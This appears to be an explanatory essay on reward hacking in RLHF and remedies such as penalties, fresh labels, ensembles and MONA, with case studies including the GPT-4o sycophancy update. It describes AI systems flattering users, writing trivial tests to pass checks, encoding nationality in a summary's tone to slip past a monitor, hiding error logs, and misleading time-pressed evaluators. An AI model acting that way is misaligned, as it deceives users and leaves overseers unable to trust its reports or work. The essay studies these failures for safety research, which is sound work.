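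Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size and β shrank as the reward model grew. On that curve, quality peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. If α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from about 7 nats to 20, and quality at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not.

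Gao and colleagues tried language models of only two sizes. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

### Why quality falls

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a response's score is its real quality plus unrelated noise, both following a bell curve. On average, half of any gain in score is real if the noise has the same variance as the quality, and 80% is real if it has a quarter of the variance. A higher score means higher expected quality in both cases, so harder optimisation has diminishing returns but does no harm.

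Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model scores a very long one highly even though the extra length no longer improves it. Gao and colleagues had seen language models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this loss of accuracy during training. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a simulated judge in place of people. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the new responses fell towards 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's collapsed.

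Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise followed by a fall than for a particular formula.

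All these results concern the gap between a reward model and the judge whose choices it learned from. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the judge's choices and what people want, as when raters choose an output that only appears good. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the systems they tested could not do.

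### Penalties and early stopping

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can try to stop training at the peak or use the penalty to keep the language model near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty only made it stop moving sooner. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

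A penalty that is too weak does not preserve quality. When Ono and colleagues set it to 0.001 in one summarising task, quality collapsed both in ordinary training and with a safeguard they had designed. At 0.01, quality under ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats and then declined.

Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, and the reward model's score can't show this because it rises throughout training. These experiments used the simulated judge to find the peak. A developer working with real people would have to keep collecting their judgements of new outputs during training, and might well notice the peak only after passing it.

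Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons lets a developer go. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain. The developer wastes information if K is well below ln M, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors if K is well above it. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

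They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew very slowly, in line with √ln M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only about 40%. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as √ln M, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. A developer should therefore expect sharply diminishing returns from more comparisons of the same kind.

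The rule is less useful for deciding when to stop training. For 300,000 comparisons, ln M is only 12.6, yet results in Ono and colleagues' training kept improving up to a divergence of about 100 nats. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, as Gao and colleagues found. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

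### Fresh human labels

A penalty keeps the language model close to the outputs that people have rated. Developers can instead let the outputs change and have people rate the new ones. The developer trains for a while, collects comparisons of the latest responses, fits a new reward model and trains again. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of β × d × ln k over a single round. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

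In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, that model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. With one round, quality fell below its starting level once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed above that level even at large distances. The gains shrank after the third round for most versions, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

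Results depended heavily on what the developer reused from earlier rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, though it takes more computation each time. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, the language model could not recover after over-optimising in the second round, even though the reward model was improving. Correcting a reward model with new labels may not undo what the language model learned from the old one.

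These were small models, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. The simulated judge was also not subject to fatigue or changes in its standards. A developer using human raters has to pay for each round and keep the raters' standards consistent between rounds.

### Several reward models at once

Another remedy, for errors peculiar to one reward model, is to train several (an ensemble) and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be wrong. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 2, 2 and −1, and all give response B 0.8. Ranking by average score favors A, 1 to 0.8, while ranking by lowest score favors B, 0.8 to −1. A third rule subtracts from the average an amount that grows with the disagreement.

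Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −t × ln(average of e<sup>−r/t</sup>)

The formula gives the average score when t is very large and the lowest score when t is very small. With t at 1, response A gets almost 0 and B still gets 0.8, so B ranks higher. Developers set their level of caution explicitly by choosing t, but the formula can't determine which level is right.

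Recent test results are mixed. Ono and colleagues compared ordinary training with an ensemble of three that used the disagreement rule and with their own method, SignCert-PO. The table shows how often the simulated judge preferred the language model's response to one written by a person.

| Task and language model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
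| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

In the last two rows, ordinary training left the language model worse than before. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage, but it did worse than ordinary training on every summarising test. Its members were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, which may explain some of the shortfall. For Pythia 1B, though, larger members did not help. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little to using the latest one. With the larger of their two reward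 model sizes, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better and came close to the results of training on all the comparisons.

Ono and colleagues cite earlier work that found an ensemble offers no protection when its members share an error, because they then agree. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will often share errors, such as scoring longer responses too highly.

SignCert-PO uses a single reward model and reduces the influence of responses whose scores are fragile. During training, the language model writes a group of responses to each request, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Ono and colleagues calculate Δ, the size of the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move a response to the other side of the average. They then multiply the response's influence on training by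 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a chosen level of doubt. If Δ is four times ε, the response keeps 75% of its influence. If Δ is smaller than ε, the influence changes sign, so training discourages a response that it would otherwise encourage.

The method kept the reward model's accuracy at around 60% and had the best result in most comparisons. A rival method that the table leaves out reached 78.3% on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ono and colleagues were testing their own proposal, ran some of the rival methods only once, and used the simulated judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings. A developer without such a judge would have to choose settings some other way, and might get worse results from any of these methods.

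### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattering or overly agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

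OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

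An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. The order reverses at 0.5. Three changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would look harmless when tested separately but reverse the order when combined. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in the update, which combined candidate improvements to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs contributed.

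The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before launch. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare the results with the old model's, suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

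The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the chatbot. If users' quick reactions favoured flattery in training, they would favour it in the tests too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

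The remedies for over-optimisation would have done little about the cause, which was an error in the judgements themselves. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, fresh thumbs data contains the same preference, and several reward models trained on it will give similar scores. A stronger penalty would have produced a milder version of the same fault. Experiments with a gold model leave out errors in the judgements.

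OpenAI mostly changed how it decides whether to launch a model. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures return part of the decision to direct oversight by people who examine the model closely. In this case, such people had noticed something that did not show up in the metrics, but they had not identified what it was. A dedicated test would catch a repeat of this fault more reliably, but only because OpenAI now knows to look for it.

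In the first account, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. A user who regrets a rash decision a month later may well judge the advice more accurately than they did when they gave it a thumbs-up. But long-term satisfaction is still an approval proxy, and a model trained to maximise it has a reason to influence how users feel later, much as an assistant judged on the tidy folder has a reason to hide the missing report. Training on approval of single steps instead removes later reactions from the reward.

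## Training on approval of single steps

When an agent's reward depends on what happens later, it can earn that reward through a series of actions that each look harmless. Suppose the office manager's assistant writes the checklist the manager will use to judge the tidied folder, and then tidies the folder. If the checklist leaves out "every report still has a copy", the assistant can delete drafts freely and still get full marks. The omission helps the assistant only if it then tidies carelessly, which a proper checklist would catch.

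*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns an agent a high total reward, where at least two steps are necessary for that reward but not sufficient by themselves. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step reward hacking is usually harder to detect because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and the agent may reach situations that no person understands.

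Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains an AI on each action using only the reward for that action, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. MONA's aim resembles that of Christiano's approval-directed agents, but MONA is a training method that the researchers could test on language models.

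### The two objectives

At step i, the agent is in situation s<sub>i</sub> and chooses an action a. Both methods train it to choose the action with the highest total of two terms:

| Method | Reward for this step | Term for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s<sub>i</sub>, a) | E[Σ γ<sup>j−i</sup> r(s<sub>j</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)], summed over all later steps j |
| MONA | r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a) | r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a) |

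In the first row, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In the second row, r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval. The ordinary agent learns from the rewards it later receives, but the MONA agent learns only from what the overseer expects.

The checklist example shows the difference, using invented scores and a γ of 1. The first score combines the immediate reward and the manager's approval.

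| Checklist | Score for writing it | Score for tidying by it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Short | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours the short checklist because its total score is 1.6, against 1.3 for the thorough one. Under MONA, the first step is trained only on its own score, which is 0.8 for the thorough checklist and 0.6 for the short one, so the assistant learns to write the thorough checklist. In the second step, it learns to tidy as well as it can by that checklist. Its total score is lower than under ordinary training, but the folder is in better order.

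This works even if the manager doesn't notice the trick, as long as she considers the thorough checklist a little more useful. If she gave both checklists 0.7, training would favour neither, and the assistant would probably keep whichever habit it started with. If she preferred short checklists, MONA would teach the assistant to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current action, for example by making a person think the action will turn out well.

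### Three experiments

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google DeepMind language model, and gave both methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward from the second step also affected training on the first.

In one experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A separate copy of the model rated the tests for correctness, and the reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests the code passed. This setup imitates a developer who can't fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

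After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged passed. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The agent under ordinary training earned a higher measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

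Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent avoided them. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Filan that the model rating the tests probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a rater that scored correctness alone. The result may depend on a preference that nobody designed, like the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 in the checklist example. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd.

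In the loan experiment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by whether income exceeded expenses gave the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

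The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent under ordinary training scored well above that, although the monitor almost never objected. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher whose income barely covered her expenses, but warned that the thin margin of an otherwise identical English applicant needed careful consideration. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

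In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent under ordinary training still hid nationality in the summary's tone, so it probably had not learned to do this to avoid a penalty. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training. The experiment is good evidence that MONA stops the agent from using the summary to pass on hidden information, but weaker evidence that monitoring taught the agent to hide it.

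The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple program on a four-by-four grid. The program earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the program should score only once. But if the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution took 10 moves and this hack took 25, they would earn 0.90 and 1.75 points.

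The researchers calculated the approval from how promising each move would be for a program that pushed in one box as intended. With MONA, the program learned the intended solution, but it became more likely to block the camera when they let it optimise over more steps. Random errors in the approval made MONA less reliable at the task, though the researchers could still find a number of steps to optimise over that gave strong performance without hacking. MONA also corrected a program that blocked the camera every time at the start of training, so it can work even when the program has already discovered the hack.

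### Where the approval comes from

The overseer can form the approval in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | They reject good plans they could not carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | They reject good plans they cannot follow |
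| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | It may predict a high reward without revealing that the reward comes from a hack |
| Finish the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and use the result | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish in a simulator and use the result | A hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
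| Let the agent finish for real and use the result | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in the two experiments with language models. The last method turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning, because r<sup>A</sup> then equals the reward the agent goes on to earn. In the checklist example, the manager would add the later score for tidying to her rating of each checklist, and the short checklist would again score higher, 1.6 to 1.3.

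Short-sighted training doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if the approval depends on a score that the agent can exploit. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the result of that copy's decision as the approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time, but it learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the copy's decision.

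A person's forecast can have a similar effect. Filan points out that MONA works if the overseer doesn't foresee the reward from a hack, or if they foresee it and recognise that the agent would get it in a bad way. The danger is that the overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent would get it. In an example he takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines a bestseller and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI.

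Lindner accepts that a strategy like this could be the best one under MONA's objective. He replies that training improves an agent through small changes, so it is unlikely to reach such a strategy unless the early steps already earn more approval than the alternatives. He also thinks someone who imagines a plan in detail is unlikely to foresee that it will succeed without seeing how, though a prediction market might predict success without showing how. The experiments can't settle this because all the approval came from language models and calculations rather than people.

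### Heath's learned overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculated, error-free approval in that experiment with a simple approval model. He trained two classifiers, one to estimate the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would earn 0.5.

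| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Games with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

Heath took the first two columns from data that Farquhar and colleagues released and did not repeat those training runs himself. The third column comes from his own pilot, in which he ran most settings only once.

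The program with learned approval neither hacked nor solved the task in about 88% of games. It could rarely push one box into the hole, so it had little chance of learning the longer sequence needed to block the camera and push in two. Heath makes the same point and says that longer training might produce either better performance or hacking. Running ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps would be a useful comparison. If that also produced no hacking, the 0% in the last column would not be evidence that learned approval is safe.

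Heath's method also needs examples of hacking to train the second classifier. These examples are easy to get in Camera Dropbox, where the researcher knows what the hack looks like. But MONA is mainly meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognise, and nobody could label examples of those.

### Good plans the overseer would reject

Using MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn that move.

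Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He says that Lee thought hard about the move, and that the commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea. A strong player might have approved it after some thought, although an amateur probably would not have. He suggests training a Go program on a good amateur's evaluations to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea, which would help measure how much performance is lost by training on approval, a question so far mostly argued rather than tested.

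A MONA agent may be able to surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately estimates how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner adds that people can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of, as he does with students' research proposals. But the proof measures success by the same reward that an agent might exploit, and it assumes accurate estimates, which a real overseer may be unable to give.

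The developer can recover some performance by training the agent on its actual rewards over the next few steps and using approval only for later steps. This usually makes the agent more capable but also leaves more room for hacking. In one counterexample, though, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. An agent may also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, so even one-step training doesn't guarantee that the agent won't hack.

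In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for more capable agents whose strategies people could no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

### Harm within one step

MONA does not prevent harm that an agent can do in a single step. In the programming experiment, both methods sometimes produced code that just listed the expected answer to each test. The team discouraged this by penalizing long code, which worked only because they knew about the trick.

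Lindner says the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, since developers typically reward one response at a time. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single response, so adopting MONA would not have prevented the flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o update encouraged.

The developer therefore has to decide how much the agent may do in one step. Lindner recommends the largest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. In the shared folder, the assistant could ask about the 60 drafts one at a time instead of all at once. Each decision would be easier to check, but the manager would have to check many more of them.

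### Step-by-step rewards in 2026

Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration as a follow-up, since nobody would build a coding agent the way the team's experiment did. He expected this to be much easier than when the project began, because reinforcement learning on language models had improved. No such demonstration seems to have appeared by October 2026. Researchers have continued to reward language models for individual steps, but mostly alongside rewards for the final result, so their findings are only indirect evidence about MONA.

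*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on both the outcome and a model's ratings of its steps. After 30 training updates, the step ratings kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. In all but one type of task, it did worse than an agent trained only on outcomes. Reducing the weight of the step ratings to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

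Such failures may occur partly because training adds up the rewards for later steps. If each needless step earns 0.5, ten of them add 5 points. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that using the lowest later reward instead of the sum substantially reduces this kind of hacking. Extra steps then can't raise the score, because the lowest reward can only stay the same or fall.

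MONA removes the sum, but it could still produce an agent that never finishes if the approval model rates every extra search as useful. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk with a model that rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work. The agent can earn undeserved reward from that model by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper uses fixed checks that only deduct points, for patterns such as repeated commands, so the agent can't earn reward from the checks themselves. The checks cover only tricks the researchers have already identified.

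## When people approve what they would reject if they knew more

Penalties, fresh labels and single-step rewards offer little protection when the overseer's judgement is wrong, as it was when the office manager allowed the 60 drafts to be deleted.

In an early example from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it on video. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the raters sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

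### Rating an agent from part of the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training when the agent sees its whole environment but the evaluator sees only part of it. In the paper's model, the evaluator reads a log and forms a belief about what probably happened. They then choose between two logs by the value they expect given that belief, with choices following the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough of these choices, a reward model learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator instead of how good it is, and training then favours the agent that looks best.

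In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. It can stop after the driver, try CUDA normally, or try CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. With a small penalty for hiding errors, the possible results have these values for the evaluator:

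- Driver only: 1
- Driver and CUDA: 11
- Driver installed, CUDA failed, error in the log: −4
- Driver installed, CUDA failed, error hidden: −5

If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If they consider each equally likely, they would value the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for an error they can see. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the evaluator would value hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is 3.

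The table compares this evaluator with a more suspicious one, who thinks a silent log hides a failure 90% of the time and whose agent succeeds only 10% of the time.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | Real value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Real value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
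| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent learns to hide errors when it is trained on the trusting evaluator's feedback. With the suspicious evaluator, it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error proves that it isn't hiding one. It should stop instead, but this evaluator would suspect it of hiding an error if it did.

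Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They define both using overestimation, the amount by which apparent value exceeds real value, and underestimation, the amount by which apparent value falls short of real value. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it causes more overestimation on average than the agent that is really best and has a higher apparent value. It shows overjustification if it causes less underestimation on average than that best agent and has a lower real value. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

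They prove that if the agent that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower real value than the best agent, it must show at least one of these failures. Apparent value equals real value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so the agent that looks best must cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the best agent. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The problem also affects methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons.

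It sometimes helps for the evaluator to be more suspicious. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure more than five times in six. But no single level of suspicion suits every task. In another example, the agent installs a package that normally reports only errors, so silence indicates success. If the evaluator trusts that silence, the agent learns to skip the installation. Otherwise, it learns to produce a long log that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

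These worlds last only three steps, and real people do not calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They add that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled even by an empty log. Such knowledge is hard to get during training, because the agent keeps changing while the evaluator's expectations come from its past behaviour.

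The manager sees only a list of the files that remain in the shared folder. If one assistant deletes all 60 old drafts without looking, and another first checks each for a second copy and keeps the one that has none, the second assistant's work looks slightly less tidy. The manager has no reason to give it credit for the checks.

### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

People can also have all the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training language models on human feedback affects evaluators in this position. They compared models before and after the training, using about 150 hours of human evaluation.

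In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it, and could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the output.

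Wen and colleagues trained one question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, fitted to users' choices between chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

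| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Increase in approval of wrong outputs, percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. For the fourth row, Wen and colleagues used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems the model solved. With the specific reward model, evaluators approved 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

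The question-answering models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The time limit partly explains the high error rates, since few people can read several thousand words in three minutes. But the people whose judgements went into the specific reward model had no time limit, and training on that model produced the largest increase in errors. A developer who collects careful judgements for training may still end up with a model that misleads people who check its work in a hurry.

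The programming result is weaker evidence about learned approval models, because the researchers designed the reward themselves. Still, the reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

Earlier experiments were designed more deliberately to produce misleading behaviour. In one by Denison and colleagues (2024), described by Lang and Forré, a language model altered a file without the knowledge of a simulated evaluator, who then believed that the model had completed a checklist. Denison and colleagues had chosen rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and, in the question-answering task, ordinary human feedback, so their result is more relevant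 to how developers build chatbots.

Lang and Forré also cite Williams and colleagues (2024), who found that training on users' feedback could produce harmful behaviour towards the users who rewarded it. The GPT-4o update similarly put users who approved of it at risk.

### When the agent influences the judgement

In these experiments, evaluators judged finished work, but people who work alongside an agent may form their opinions while it argues for one of the options. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic tested how much this affects experienced analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options.

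For each decision, the researchers secretly chose one option at random for the agent to favour. The agent had to argue for it without distorting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it. Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them.

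When explaining their decisions, 77% of analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% said that the arguments came from AI. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The agent had less influence on the overall recommendation. When it favoured an approach that covered all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069).

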